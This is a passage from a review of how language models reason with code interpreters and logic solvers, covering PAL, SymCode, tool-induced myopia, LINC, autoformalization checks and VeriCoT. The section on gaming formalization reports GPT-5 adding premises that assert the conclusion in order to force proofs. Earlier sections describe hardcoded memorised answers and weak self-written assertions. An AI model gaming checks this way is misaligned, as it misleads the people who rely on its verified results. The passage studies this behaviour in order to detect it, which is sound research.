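PAL changes both the notation and the way the system gets its result. To separate the two, Gao's team had Codex write the program and then state the result itself instead of running it. Codex solved only 23.2% of GSM8K, little better than the 19.7% it solved with no reasoning. But it had to state the result without first working through the program line by line, so this was a harsh test of code as a notation.

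Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, gave the models that room. They tested six models on 40 kinds of algorithmic task, such as sorting, long arithmetic and finding routes through a network, under three conditions:

| How the system reached its answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model reasoned in prose | 17.21% |
| The model wrote a program and worked through it in its own text | 17.37% |
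| Python ran the same program | 48.84% |

The difference between the first two rows is within the margin of error. For 33.1% of the programs, Python produced the right answer and the model did not, while the reverse happened for 1.6%. Almost all of the gain in these tests came from running the code.

The size of that gain probably doesn't generalize to other settings. A short program can completely solve these tasks, but not most questions. The models, which included GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are well behind current ones. All three conditions also required JSON output, which can reduce accuracy. Still, the finding gives no reason to expect that writing traces in Python-like notation improves accuracy when no interpreter runs them.

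Notation affects how well a model translates a question into code. When Gao's team replaced meaningful variable names with single letters, PAL's score on GSM8K fell from 71.8% to 59.0%, below the 63.1% for prose in the same test. Writing each solution as a one-line expression lowered the score to 47.8%. An interpreter runs all these versions equally well, so the losses must come from the code the model writes. Coding skill matters too. The older text-davinci-001 solved 26.5% of the problems in prose but only 8.6% with PAL. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Program-of-Thought Works for Reasoning?*, found that programs of medium complexity made the best training examples for LLaMA models, though complexity mattered less for the largest one.

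### Programs that misread the question

Another of PAL's examples concerns a bakery that bakes 200 loaves, sells 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and gets 6 unsold loaves back from a grocery store. How many loaves does it have left? The returned loaves go back into stock, so the answer is 200 − 132 + 6 = 74. The prose solution that Gao and colleagues print subtracts them instead and arrives at 62. A program can contain the same misreading:

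```
baked = 200
sold = 93 + 39
returned = 6
answer = baked - sold - returned
```

Like the faulty program for the cinema tickets, it runs without an error. It returns 62.

Most of the mistakes that remain once an interpreter does the arithmetic are of this kind. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, developed nearly the same method as PAL at about the same time and also tested it on questions about company accounts. Because these questions often involve figures in the millions, the gains were large. On FinQA, Codex's accuracy rose from 40.4% to 64.5%. The team then examined 198 failures on another financial dataset. In 47% of them, the program gave a variable the wrong value, for instance by taking the wrong figure from a table. In 33%, the values were right but the calculation was wrong, and 15% had both faults. The other 5% were actually correct.

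A successful run therefore guarantees only that the reported result came from the code and that the arithmetic is right, apart from ordinary Python's small rounding errors with decimals. As with `print(40)` for the cinema tickets, a model that has memorized the bakery problem could write `answer = 74`. Changing an input can expose this. If the bakery had baked 300 loaves, a program that calculates the answer would return 174, but one with the answer written in would still return 74 or have no input to change.

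Some questions also need judgements that nobody can write as ordinary code, such as whether a remark is sarcastic. *Chain of Code* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2023) lets the model write such a step as a call to a function that doesn't exist, like `is_sarcastic(...)`. Python runs the program line by line, and when it fails on a line, the model supplies the result and Python continues. The method scored 84% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 difficult tasks, which was 12 points better than prose reasoning. The guarantee of correct execution now covers only the lines that Python ran. If a program counts the fruit on a shopping list and the model wrongly classes a pepper as a fruit, the total will be wrong even though Python added correctly.

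### SymCode's scripts and assertions

PAL's programs mostly do arithmetic. *SymCode* (Bagheri Nezhad, Li and Agrawal, October 2025) tackles competition maths by having the model write its whole reasoning as one Python script. The script uses SymPy, an algebra library that can solve equations exactly and keeps √2 as √2 instead of rounding it to 1.414. The model is prompted to explain each step in a comment, declare the known properties of each unknown (for example, that it is a positive integer), check the solution and print only the final answer. The checks are assertions, lines that stop the program if a condition is false. An extended version, SymCode+, sends any error message back to the model, which gets two or three attempts to repair the script.

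The table compares SymCode+ with the best of three ways of prompting for prose reasoning, in per cent.

| Model | MATH-500, prose → SymCode+ | OlympiadBench, prose → SymCode+ | AIME 2024–25, prose → SymCode+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (90B) | 64.4 → 68.8 | 36.8 → 36.8 | 23.3 → 31.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 93.4 → 91.4 | 68.0 → 80.0 | 51.7 → 65.0 |
| GPT-OSS (20B) | 88.4 → 93.2 | 24.8 → 38.4 | 11.6 → 21.6 |

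The gains were generally larger on the harder sets, although the AIME set has only 60 problems, so GPT-5-nano's 13-point gain there amounts to eight problems. Llama, the weakest coder, depended on the repairs. Without them, it scored 31.2% on OlympiadBench, lower than when it reasoned in prose.

Exact algebra seems to contribute the most to SymCode's accuracy. Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues tested GPT-5-nano on the AIME problems, removing one part of the system after another. Accuracy fell from 65.0% to 61.7% without repairs, and to 58.5% without assertions as well. Replacing SymPy with ordinary numerical Python brought it down to 48.3%, below the best prose result. The team left PAL out of the main comparison because early trials suggested that it handled answers in the form of expressions poorly. It is therefore unclear how much SymCode adds to earlier methods, since Chen's team was already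 using SymPy in 2022.

The model writes the assertions itself, and they can leave important steps unchecked. One printed script finds the length of QT in a problem where triangle ABC has sides AB = 4, BC = 6 and AC = 8, and squares ABQR and BCST lie outside the triangle. The script puts A at (0, 0) and B at (4, 0), solves two equations for the position of C, constructs Q and T, and correctly prints 2√10. Its two assertions check only that C is 8 from A and 6 from B, which are the equations SymPy has just solved. If the model had reversed the signs in the line for T, the second square would lie on the wrong side of BC, and the script would pass both assertions and print 8.

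The same script shows that the model may still do some of the calculation itself. The script needs the horizontal distance from B to C, which it could have computed from the coordinates it had solved for. Instead, the model wrote in the correct value, 3/2, so the interpreter didn't compute it.

Bagheri Nezhad's team also sorted GPT-5-nano's mistakes on the AIME problems. When the model reasoned in prose, 41.4% of its mistakes were arithmetic errors and 34.5% were faulty logic. With SymCode, 56.2% came from misinterpreting the problem and 31.3% from using SymPy or Python incorrectly. Coding mistakes often cause an error message that the model can use to repair the program, but misreading the problem usually doesn't. SymCode is also of little use for proofs, such as those by induction or contradiction, because SymPy has no natural way to express them.

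### Searching for an answer instead of proving it

All these tests score the final answer. *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, November 2025) studied how using an interpreter affects the rest of the solution. The researchers used GPT-5 to select 1,679 competition problems for which Python is useful but not sufficient, and called the set PyMath. When two of them labelled a sample of 40 problems, both agreed with 76.2% of GPT-5's choices, so some of the problems probably don't belong in the set.

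Seven models solved 1,000 of the problems with and without a code interpreter. The models could decide for themselves when to use it. The study scored the solutions in four ways:

- Accuracy is the share of correct final answers.
- The miss rate is the share of steps in a reference solution that the model's solution lacks, according to GPT-5.
- The win rate comes from showing GPT-5 a model's two solutions in random order and asking which has fewer serious errors in logic, assumptions, strategy and algebra.
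- The step score comes from a smaller model trained on about 800,000 labelled steps of mathematics to judge whether each step is correct.

The last three are meant to describe the reasoning behind correct answers. In the table, all figures are percentages, and each arrow points from the figure without an interpreter to the figure with one.

| Model | Accuracy | Miss rate | Win rate with interpreter | Step score |
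|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0 → 28.7 | 45.7 → 49.9 | 41.4 | 93.0 → 88.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6 → 27.0 | 48.1 → 49.9 | 45.6 | 88.6 → 85.9 |
| o4-mini | 45.1 → 64.4 | 45.5 → 47.6 | 50.9 | 73.6 → 67.9 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5 → 71.9 | 38.8 → 43.8 | 44.0 | 57.5 → 50.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3 → 25.1 | 54.2 → 56.6 | 47.3 | 65.0 → 68.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4 → 45.7 | 40.2 → 40.9 | 45.4 | 81.5 → 78.8 |
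| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 → 40.5 | 50.9 → 52.8 | 58.6 | 77.9 → 57.8 |
| Average | 37.8 → 43.3 | 46.2 → 48.8 | 47.6 | 76.7 → 71.1 |

On average, the interpreter improved the answers but made the solutions worse. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues call this "tool-induced myopia" because the model narrows its reasoning to what the tool can compute. It tries cases by computer, finds a pattern or a best value, and reports it without proving that it is right.

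In one of their examples, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to find every set of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. The model's script tried all 15 ways of pairing the numbers, for starting numbers up to some limit, and found three sets, whose smallest numbers are 1, 2 and 6. The model wrote that this "strongly suggests these are the only solutions". They are, but the search didn't prove it, because it left infinitely many starting numbers untested.

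A few lines of algebra would have completed the proof. If the smallest number is n, the sum of two products is at least n(n + 3) + (n + 1)(n + 2), or 2n² + 6n + 2. The third product is at most (n + 4)(n + 5), or n² + 9n + 20. The two sides can be equal only if

2n² + 6n + 2 ≤ n² + 9n + 20, which simplifies to (n − 6)(n + 3) ≤ 0.

So n is at most 6. The script has only six starting numbers to try, and the same search becomes a complete proof. Checking cases by computer is legitimate mathematics as long as somebody has shown that there are no other cases.

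In another example, a "lame king" moves like a chess king but never within its own column. It starts in the top-left corner of a 7 × 7 board, and the task is to find the most squares it can visit without repeating one. The model o4-mini correctly answered 43. Its solution mentioned a sharper counting argument for the upper limit without giving it, and referred to a computer search for the path. A path of 43 squares shows that 43 is possible, but it doesn't rule out 44. The missing argument is that every move takes the king to a neighbouring column, so it alternates between odd and even columns. The three even columns contain 21 squares, so the king can visit at most 22 squares in the odd columns and 43 in total.

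The gap between the two kinds of solution generally widened as models called the interpreter more often. Solutions tended to miss more reference steps, lose more comparisons and get lower step scores as calls rose from 0–3 per problem to 12 or more. Longer or more complicated code made no clear difference. The researchers see this as evidence that reliance on the tool causes the decline, but harder problems may both need more calls and have more steps to miss. With an interpreter, models also made fewer mistakes in algebra and arithmetic and more in logic, assumptions and strategy.

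### How strong the evidence is

The interpreter's effect varied widely between models. Accuracy rose by 19.3 points for o4-mini and 12.5 for Claude Opus 4, but by only 1.3 on average for the other five, whose reasoning also got somewhat worse. o4-mini and Claude Opus 4 were the only models whose solutions GPT-5 preferred when they used an interpreter, although both missed more reference steps and got lower step scores with it.

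The results depend heavily on GPT-5, which chose the problems, compared the solutions, identified the missing steps and classified the errors. It also judged its own solutions. Even without an interpreter, solutions with correct answers lacked 46.2% of the reference steps, presumably often because they were shorter or took another valid route. A rise of 2.6 points is small by comparison. GPT-5 had the worst step score of the seven models even though it solved the most problems, so the step scores are of little use for comparing models.

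The researchers also read 70 solutions themselves, taking the ten from each model that looked most suspect on the other measures, and found the problem in 54.3% of them. This confirms that the problem exists, but it doesn't show how common it is because they chose the most suspect solutions.

One of two remedies tried on GPT-4.1 was a prompt instruction to treat code and its results "only as helpful hints" and to derive the solution mathematically. GPT-5 then rated the new solutions above the old ones in 52.7% of comparisons, but accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%, almost as low as without an interpreter.

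The other remedy was direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the better one in each pair more likely. Both responses reached the same answer, but GPT-4.1 had rewritten parts of the worse one to rely on the computer's output and skip steps. After training, the miss rate fell from 49.9% to 46.6%, and GPT-5 preferred the new solutions in 58.2% of comparisons. Accuracy rose by about 0.6 percentage points to 27.6%, but the step score fell from 85.9% to 83.3%. The rewriting instructions suggested stock phrases about what a numerical check shows, so the model may partly have learned to avoid those phrases. Nobody has yet tested the training on another model.

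### How reasoning models use an interpreter now

PAL ran one program at the end, whereas current reasoning models switch between prose and code. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* describes the usual setup, in which the model writes a piece of code, a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) runs it, and the model reads the output or error message before continuing. Variables stay in memory between calls, so the model can build on earlier results.

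Models with similar accuracy can differ widely in how often they run code. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-120B ran code on 99.7% of problems and MiniMax-M2.7 on 66.4%. Both scored 99.2% on the 2025 AIME, and on a harder set of olympiad questions they scored 77.3% and 76.3%. GPT-OSS-120B's responses averaged 21,600 tokens, while the prose solutions in the SymCode tests averaged between about 1,800 and 3,000, depending on the prompt. SymCode's lead over prose may therefore not hold against models whose reasoning is as long as GPT-OSS-120B's.

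How a model uses the interpreter may matter more than how often it does so. In *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter*, Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2026) compared three small models on a set of symbolic puzzles. Qwen3-8B, which solved 66.5% of them, checked its results and worked backwards from the goal in at least 96% of its responses. It also abandoned a failed approach and tried another in 44%, whereas the two weaker models did so in 9% and 7%. All three models broke problems into smaller parts.

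Comparing three models can't show that these habits cause success, so the team also trained models on solutions that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had rewritten to include them. After a further stage of reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 49.5% accuracy on three maths sets, compared with 44.7% after the same training without the rewriting. A coding version of that model gained 1.2 points. But Qwen3-8B, which already had the habits, dropped from 74.0% to 65.6%. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues suspect that the rewritten solutions shortened its responses and displaced useful patterns from its earlier training.

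Switching between prose and code also weakens the link between the program and the answer. Unlike in PAL, the model writes the final answer itself after reading the output, so it can miscopy or disregard a correct result. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) categorizes such cases as "Tool Ignored" and uses an LLM judge to check whether the code in a response returned a correct result. A log of the calls records what the interpreter computed, but a person or another model still has to work out whether the final answer depends on it.

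## Translating a whole problem for a logic solver

A model that writes a program still has to plan the solution, because an interpreter only carries out the steps it receives. In 2023, three research groups built systems that leave the planning to a solver as well. The model translates the premises and the question into formulas, and the solver works out what follows. The solver doesn't make faulty inferences, so most of the remaining mistakes are in the translation, where they are harder to detect.

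### Three systems from 2023

In *Logic-LM* (2023), a model writes the problem in a symbolic language that suits the task. A deterministic solver then computes the answer, and a model or a set of rules translates the result into ordinary language. The reasoning is sound as long as the translation of the problem is correct. SatLM, which another group developed at about the same time, used a similar design for arithmetic as well as logic.

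The third group, Olausson, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *LINC*, had the model translate every sentence into first-order logic. One of their premises is "When a person reads a book, that person gains knowledge", which becomes:

```
all x. all y. (Person(x) & Reads(x, y) & Book(y) → Gains(x, Knowledge))
```

LINC then answers the question in three steps.

1. The model translates the whole problem ten times, with some randomness, so the translations differ.
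2. Prover9, an automated theorem prover, processes each translation. It labels the conclusion true if it follows from the premises, false if its negation follows, and uncertain if neither does. Translations with syntax errors drop out.
3. The most common label becomes the answer.

The vote counts labels, not formulas, so two translations with different meanings can support the same answer.

On FOLIO, a set of short English arguments also used in the CRANE experiments, LINC raised the accuracy of the small open model StarCoder+ from 41.8% to 56.0% and that of GPT-3.5 from 54.9% to 62.6%. GPT-4 scored 72.5% with LINC and 75.3% with prose reasoning, a difference within the margin of error. The gains were larger on ProofWriter, whose computer-generated problems average about 19 premises, compared with FOLIO's five. GPT-4 reached 98.3% on ProofWriter with LINC, 26 points more than with prose reasoning.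 GPT-3.5 did no better than guessing in prose when a proof needed more than one step, but with LINC its accuracy was nearly perfect even at five steps.

When the model wrote the formulas but then chose the label itself, they didn't seem to help. As with PAL, the gain came from running the tool.

### Different mistakes in logic and in prose

GPT-4 scored similarly on FOLIO when reasoning in prose and when using LINC, but it got mostly different problems wrong. Of 182 problems, it missed 24 only in prose, 29 only with LINC, and 21 both ways. Olausson and colleagues found that 16 of those 21 questions were ambiguous or faulty.

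GPT-4 sometimes drew invalid inferences when it reasoned in prose. In one problem, students with an F1 visa must apply for authorisation if they want to work, and Mike must apply for authorisation. GPT-4 concluded that Mike has an F1 visa, although other students might have to apply too.

When LINC failed, the translation had usually left out information. One problem takes the premise about books, adds that Harry read *Walden*, and asks whether Harry gained knowledge. The translation never stated that Harry is a person, so Prover9 returned "uncertain". Another translation used a single predicate for "Nazi German politician", so the prover could not conclude that the politician was German.

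LINC answered "uncertain" for 57% of the problems, compared with 41% for reasoning in prose. Its precision on "true" and "false" answers was higher, at 93% against 81%, but its recall was lower, at 60% against 75%. Olausson and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4's translations, which often lost information but rarely added anything false.

### A valid proof of an unsupported conclusion

A translation that does add something false can make the solver prove too much. Suppose a sign reads "Only members may enter", and Ann is a member. With ∀x for "for every x", the correct translation of the sign is

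∀x (MayEnter(x) → Member(x))

but a model might reverse the arrow:

∀x (Member(x) → MayEnter(x))

Under the reversed rule, "Ann may not enter" contradicts the fact that she is a member, so the premises entail that she may enter. The proof is valid, but the sign doesn't support its conclusion, because the sign only excludes non-members and Ann may still need a ticket. With the correct formula, neither "Ann may enter" nor its negation follows, so the answer is "uncertain".

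The reversed rule also omits the sign's actual restriction. If Bob is not a member, the correct formula implies that he may not enter, but the reversed one leaves open whether he may.

GPT-4 made the same reversal in Mike's visa case, but it did so in a reasoning step, which a reader could check against the premises. In Ann's case, the mistake is in a premise, and every later step is correct. LINC's vote would help only if most of the ten translations had the arrow pointing in the right direction.

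### Testing the formulas on concrete cases

*Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers* (Raza and Milic-Frayling, IJCAI 2025) presents semantic self-verification, a method that checks a translation against small examples. In one problem, from an American law school admission test, Stacy doesn't repair any type of machine that Yolanda repairs. A faulty translation used "there exists" instead of "for all", so it required only that there be at least one type of machine that they don't both repair.

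For each rule, the model generates two concrete cases from the English text, one that the rule allows and one that it forbids. Here, Stacy repairs radios and Yolanda repairs televisions in the allowed case, and both repair televisions in the forbidden case. The solver then tests each case together with the formula, and the allowed case must be satisfiable and the forbidden one unsatisfiable. The faulty formula fails because it lets both women repair televisions as long as there is another type they don't both repair.

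If a case fails, the model can try to repair the formulas, and the system tries fresh translations. The system marks an answer as verified only if every rule passes both of its tests and the program meets some general conditions, such as returning a single answer. The table gives the results with GPT-4, in per cent. Coverage is the share of all questions whose answers the system marks as verified. For precision, an answer counts as correct if it matches the answer key.

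| Dataset | Accuracy, Logic-LM | Accuracy, self-verification | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR-LSAT (law school test) | 43.0 | 71.3 | 21.7 | 94.0 |
| FOLIO | 78.9 | 80.9 | 25.0 | 98.0 |
| LogicalDeduction | 87.6 | 89.7 | 43.7 | 100 |
| PrOntoQA | 83.2 | 100 | 66.0 | 100 |
| ProofWriter | 79.7 | 98.0 | 75.2 | 98.7 |

About ten verified answers disagreed with the answer keys. Raza and Milic-Frayling concluded that the keys were wrong every time, which would make precision 100% throughout. For the law questions, they confirmed the key errors against the original exam. But only about 50 law answers were verified, and 50 correct answers in a row are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 6%. Precision here also measures only whether the answers are correct, and in a multiple-choice test a wrong formula can still lead to the right option.

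The method would probably catch the reversed rule about members, because the reversed formula allows "Bob is not a member and may enter", which should be impossible. But it can miss an error when the model misreads a sentence the same way twice. GPT-3.5 translated "Fiona is quiet" as "Fiona is not quiet" in both a program and its test case, so the wrong formula passed. In another failure, a program used the same property for "nice" and "kind", and neither test case distinguished them. With GPT-3.5, the method verified no answers on two of the five datasets.

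### How often well-formed translations are wrong

Many studies judge a translation by whether the solver reaches the expected label. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, that incorrect formulas can also produce the right label. A wrong label doesn't show which sentences were mistranslated, or how many.

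Comparing formulas directly is difficult too, because a sentence can have several reasonable translations. A translation of "Every student passed some exam" can use a relation between students and exams, or a single predicate, "passed some exam". The second is shorter but can't express which exam a student passed. A solver can't compare the two until somebody specifies how their vocabularies correspond.

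Differences in method partly explain why earlier studies disagreed about how well models translate. In *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?*, Brunello, Geatti and colleagues (2025) found that a formula with "some" and "every" mixed up received a perfect score on one popular similarity measure. They instead gave each model the vocabulary and used a solver to test whether its formula was equivalent to a reference formula. Under these conditions, chat models such as o3-mini translated single sentences well. Choosing a suitable vocabulary for a whole text is a separate task, and the 2026 survey found no study that directly measured how well models do it.

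Without a fixed vocabulary, proof assistants can accept many translations that are not faithful to the source. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (Xu, Quan and Freitas, 2026) compared several methods of translating text for proof assistants. On e-SNLI, a set of everyday sentences with explanations, the highest acceptance rate was 99.7%, but at most 66.3% of the translations were both accepted and faithful. On the simpler, artificial sentences of ProntoQA, nearly all were faithful. The same language model wrote the translations and judged their faithfulness, so the exact figures are uncertain.

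Feedback from software mainly improves the form of a translation. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) reports a best pass rate of 20.3% for formalising material from a logic textbook. Letting models work as agents made more of their output compile but didn't raise the pass rate. Most of the outputs that compiled but failed had the right kind of expression with the wrong meaning.

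### Do models bend the translation to get a proof?

A model that writes both the premises and the proof could change the premises until the proof works. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 for this on 303 problems in Lean. They counted a translation as gaming if its errors allowed a proof that a faithful translation would not allow, regardless of intent.

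In the first set of tests, each model wrote the translation and the proof together. In some versions it chose its own answer, and in others it had to prove a given answer or report failure. The version that most encouraged unfaithful translation hinted that a literal translation might not be enough. The researchers asked for a proof that the conclusion was true and, separately, a proof that it was false. Unless the premises contradict one another, faithful translations can't support both proofs.

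The models mostly reported failure instead of forcing a proof. When they chose their own answers, 94% to 98% of their "true" and "false" answers were correct. Across all these tests, a judge model found unfaithful formulas behind 29 of 124 wrong answers. The share was 35% with the hint and 16% without it, but both figures are based on few cases. Many of the other wrong answers may be due to faults in the questions or the judge, since a valid proof from faithful premises should give the right answer.

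In the second set, the model first wrote the premises and then had to prove the conclusion without changing them. GPT-5 added premises in 107 of 909 runs, and more than half of these additions asserted the conclusion itself. Software can detect such changes by comparing the two versions of the premises. DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed its premises, but it sometimes mistranslated them at the start, and this comparison can't detect that error.

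One problem states that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo and asks whether it won the most at the last summer Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 translated both sentences into the same formula, which made the proof trivial. Its answer, "true", matched the answer key, although the formulas left out the link between Tokyo and the last summer Olympics. GPT-5 translated the sentences into different formulas, couldn't complete the proof, and added the conclusion as a premise. It then answered "uncertain" because it identified the added premise as illegitimate.

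The judge overlooked some errors, including a translation that turned "a design by Max" into a design that Max adores. So although Kim and colleagues found no systematic gaming in the first set of tests, they can't rule out subtler cases.

### Translating back and comparing candidates

One proposed repair is to translate the formula back into English. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, turned 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law into formulas, translated these back into English, and formalised the English again. Z3 checked whether the two formulas for each rule were equivalent. If they weren't, a model identified the first step that had gone wrong and corrected it.

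With Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, between 44.7% and 67.1% of the rules passed before any repair. After repair, Claude reached about 85% on both sets of laws. GPT-5.2 reached 82.7% and 78.9% when it diagnosed its own errors, but 90.7% and 94.7% when Claude did the diagnosis. GPT-5.2 had traced its errors to the first translation almost every time, largely because its prompt had it examine that step first.

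Passing the round-trip check is only moderate evidence of a faithful translation. A small model compared each original rule with its back-translation and found a serious change of meaning in about 16% of the rules that passed and 29% of those that failed. If a model reverses the rule about members, the back-translation will probably read "Members may enter". Translating that sentence gives the same faulty formula, so the check passes. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) also warns that a successful round trip doesn't always mean the first translation was correct. It compares the original and the back-translation clause by clause, in both directions.

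Another repair starts with several candidate translations, as in LINC's vote or systems that have several models translate the same text. In *Safe Autoformalization*, Acar and Goldweber (2026) use a solver to order the candidates by strength. For the rule "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated", the strongest candidates require certificates from both sides plus either a signed payment token or an approved network address. A weaker one requires only the certificates, and the weakest accepts any valid credentials.

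If the formula is a rule to enforce, it must not admit anything that the text forbids. The search starts with a strict candidate and tries progressively weaker ones. At each step, a language model checks only the newly admitted cases against the text. For example, if the text says the service must require proof of authorisation for payments, requests with a certificate but no token don't satisfy it, so the search stops. A wrong refusal makes the final rule stricter than necessary, but only a wrong acceptance can let a violation through.

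Experts found the chosen formula safe in all 20 cases from Amazon's cloud security, whereas a majority vote chose an unsafe formula in 25% of them. When the same language model judged each candidate as a whole, without the ordering, it chose an unsafe formula in 25% of cases and rejected every candidate in another 30%. Among 152 further rules, the researchers confirmed three unsafe choices, but they checked only the choices a judge had flagged, so there may be more.

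### Texts that resist translation

Everyday writing omits facts that readers already know, such as that Harry is a person. A model allowed to fill in such facts may also add claims that the text doesn't support. In the first set of tests by Kim and colleagues, 11 of the 29 unfaithful additions were unstated general knowledge, the most common kind.

General rules with exceptions are also hard to translate, because in ordinary first-order logic a new premise never cancels an earlier conclusion. The formulas for "every bird flies" and "Pingu is a bird that doesn't fly" contradict each other, so together they entail everything. The translator has to write each exception into the rule, but "birds fly" doesn't list them, and in legal texts they may be in another section. Amrollahi and colleagues formalised each rule separately, and exception clauses were among the recurring difficulties in the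 26 rules that none of their repair methods could fix. The back-translation sometimes restated an exception as a positive rule, and the next translation then reversed its meaning. Other difficult rules had nested conditions, limits that depended on another quantity, or concepts missing from the fixed vocabulary.

Words such as "authenticated" or "safe" are too vague to define exactly in a formula. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2026) leaves such judgements to a language model. The model judges separately whether it can verify each basic statement and whether it can refute it. If it can do both, its knowledge is inconsistent, and if it can do neither, its knowledge is incomplete. The reasoning software uses a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction doesn't imply every other statement. In a test on drug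 safety, the software found 92 contradictions, including an inference that opioids are not addictive, and could still reason about the rest. It can't detect a wrong judgement unless that judgement conflicts with another.

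## Checking a finished chain of thought step by step with a solver

LINC and similar systems hand the reasoning to a solver. Another approach lets the model reason in prose, then checks the finished chain of thought one step at a time. The checker doesn't have to solve the problem, and if a chain fails, it can identify the step responsible. But written arguments leave many of their premises unstated, so a solver can't tell whether a step follows until those premises are added.

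### Natural Program

An early step-by-step checker, described in *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), used no solver. Ling, Fang and colleagues first asked GPT-3.5 Turbo whether whole chains of thought were correct, using 50 valid chains and 50 with mistakes for each of six datasets. The model accepted 97% of the valid chains but caught only 7% of the faulty ones. Its overall accuracy was 52%, which is about chance level.

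The researchers suspected that irrelevant text was distracting the model. They designed Natural Program, a format in which every step names its premises. A solution to a question about rainfall looks like this:

```
#1. March had 0.81 inches of rain.
#2. April had 0.35 inches less than March.
#3. How much rain did April have?
#4. (by #1, #2) April had 0.81 - 0.35 = 0.46 inches.
```

The model checks line 4 given only that line, the two lines it cites, and a worked example of a check. A chain passes only if every step passes.

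This raised accuracy to 69%. The checker now caught 54% of the faulty chains and accepted 85% of the valid ones. Accuracy was 57% when the model saw all the earlier lines instead of only the cited ones, and 53% without the worked example. Discarding the chains that failed the check made the final answers slightly less accurate, partly because some of those chains had reached correct answers by faulty reasoning. In one, the model solved the rainfall problem but cited only line 2.

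GPT-3.5 Turbo both wrote and checked the chains, so a misunderstanding that caused a mistake could also keep the model from noticing it. In one problem, Melanie has 10 quarters and 17 pennies, then receives 27 pennies from her father and 19 from her mother, which gives her 63 pennies. The model took "pennies" to mean an amount of money, converted the quarters into 250 pennies, and accepted this step when checking it.

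Repeating the check hardly helps with such mistakes. On a set of addition and subtraction problems, Ling and colleagues increased the number of votes on each step from one to ten. The share of correct solutions that passed rose from 86% to 92%, but the share of wrong solutions that the checker caught rose only from 38% to 40%. Voting cancels out random errors, so most of the missed errors were evidently not random.

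### How VeriCoT works

Feng, Weir and colleagues (2026), in *VERICOT*, use the solver Z3 to decide whether each step follows. VeriCoT keeps a list of established formulas, which is empty at the start. After splitting the chain into steps, it takes them in order:

1. A language model translates the step into a formula, using the vocabulary of the earlier formulas. If a term is missing, such as a function for a person's age, the model adds it and tries again, up to three times. If this fails, the step is "untranslatable".
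2. Z3 tests whether the established formulas contradict the step. If they do, the label is "contradiction", and the step stays off the list.
3. Z3 tests whether the established formulas entail the step. If they do, the step joins the list.
4. If they do neither, a language model looks for supporting premises in the question, the source document or common sense. It translates them into formulas, and the system drops any that contradict the list.
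5. Z3 tests whether the step follows once the new premises are on the list. If it still doesn't, the step is "ungrounded".
6. An LLM judge can then assess the premises. It decides whether the source supports a premise taken from the text, and whether a common-sense premise is acceptable in context.

A chain passes only if no step receives an error label. The user gets the formulas and a list of the premises in English.

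### Charlie's benefits

In the paper's main example, a document says that children qualify for benefits if they are under 21 and live with a parent. The question is whether Charlie, born in 2005 and living with his parent Bob, qualifies in 2023.

| Step in the chain | Premise that VeriCoT adds | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob | The same statement | Question |
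| 2. Charlie is at most 18 in 2023 | A person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth | Common sense |
| 3. A child of 18 or under who lives with a parent qualifies | A child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies | Document |
| 4. Charlie qualifies in 2023 | None | |

At step 2, the list contains Charlie's year of birth but nothing about ages, so it neither entails nor contradicts the step. The new premise is

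∀x ∀y (age(x, y) ≤ y − birthYear(x))

For Charlie in 2023, this gives an upper limit of 2023 − 2005 = 18, so the step follows.

Step 3 uses the age of 18, which the document doesn't mention. The document's rule for people under 21 still entails the narrower rule in step 3, because anyone aged 18 or under is also under 21. Step 4 follows from formulas already on the list.

Small changes to the example would produce error labels. If step 4 were "Charlie doesn't qualify", it would contradict the list. If the document had no rule about parents, step 3 would be ungrounded. A step containing a phrase that the logic can't express would be untranslatable.

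Feng and colleagues also describe a chain that says Charlie is "at most 15" as a contradiction, but by their own formulas it is only ungrounded. The premise sets an upper limit of 18, so Charlie could be 15 or 17. A contradiction would also require a lower limit, such as a rule that a person's age is at least the current year minus the birth year, minus one. Under that rule, Charlie would be at least 17.

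### Three chains that failed

VeriCoT can send its findings back to the model, which then revises the chain. The paper shows an example of each kind of failure, along with the revision.

"Ungrounded" was the most common label. In one ProofWriter puzzle, a mouse eats a tiger, and a series of rules implies that the mouse visits a rabbit. The model's argument was sound except for an unnecessary remark that no other animal eats anything. The chain failed because of this remark and passed once the model removed it. The remark was false, since the rabbit eats the dog in the puzzle. VeriCoT tests for contradictions before it searches the document for premises, so it can label a false step only as ungrounded.

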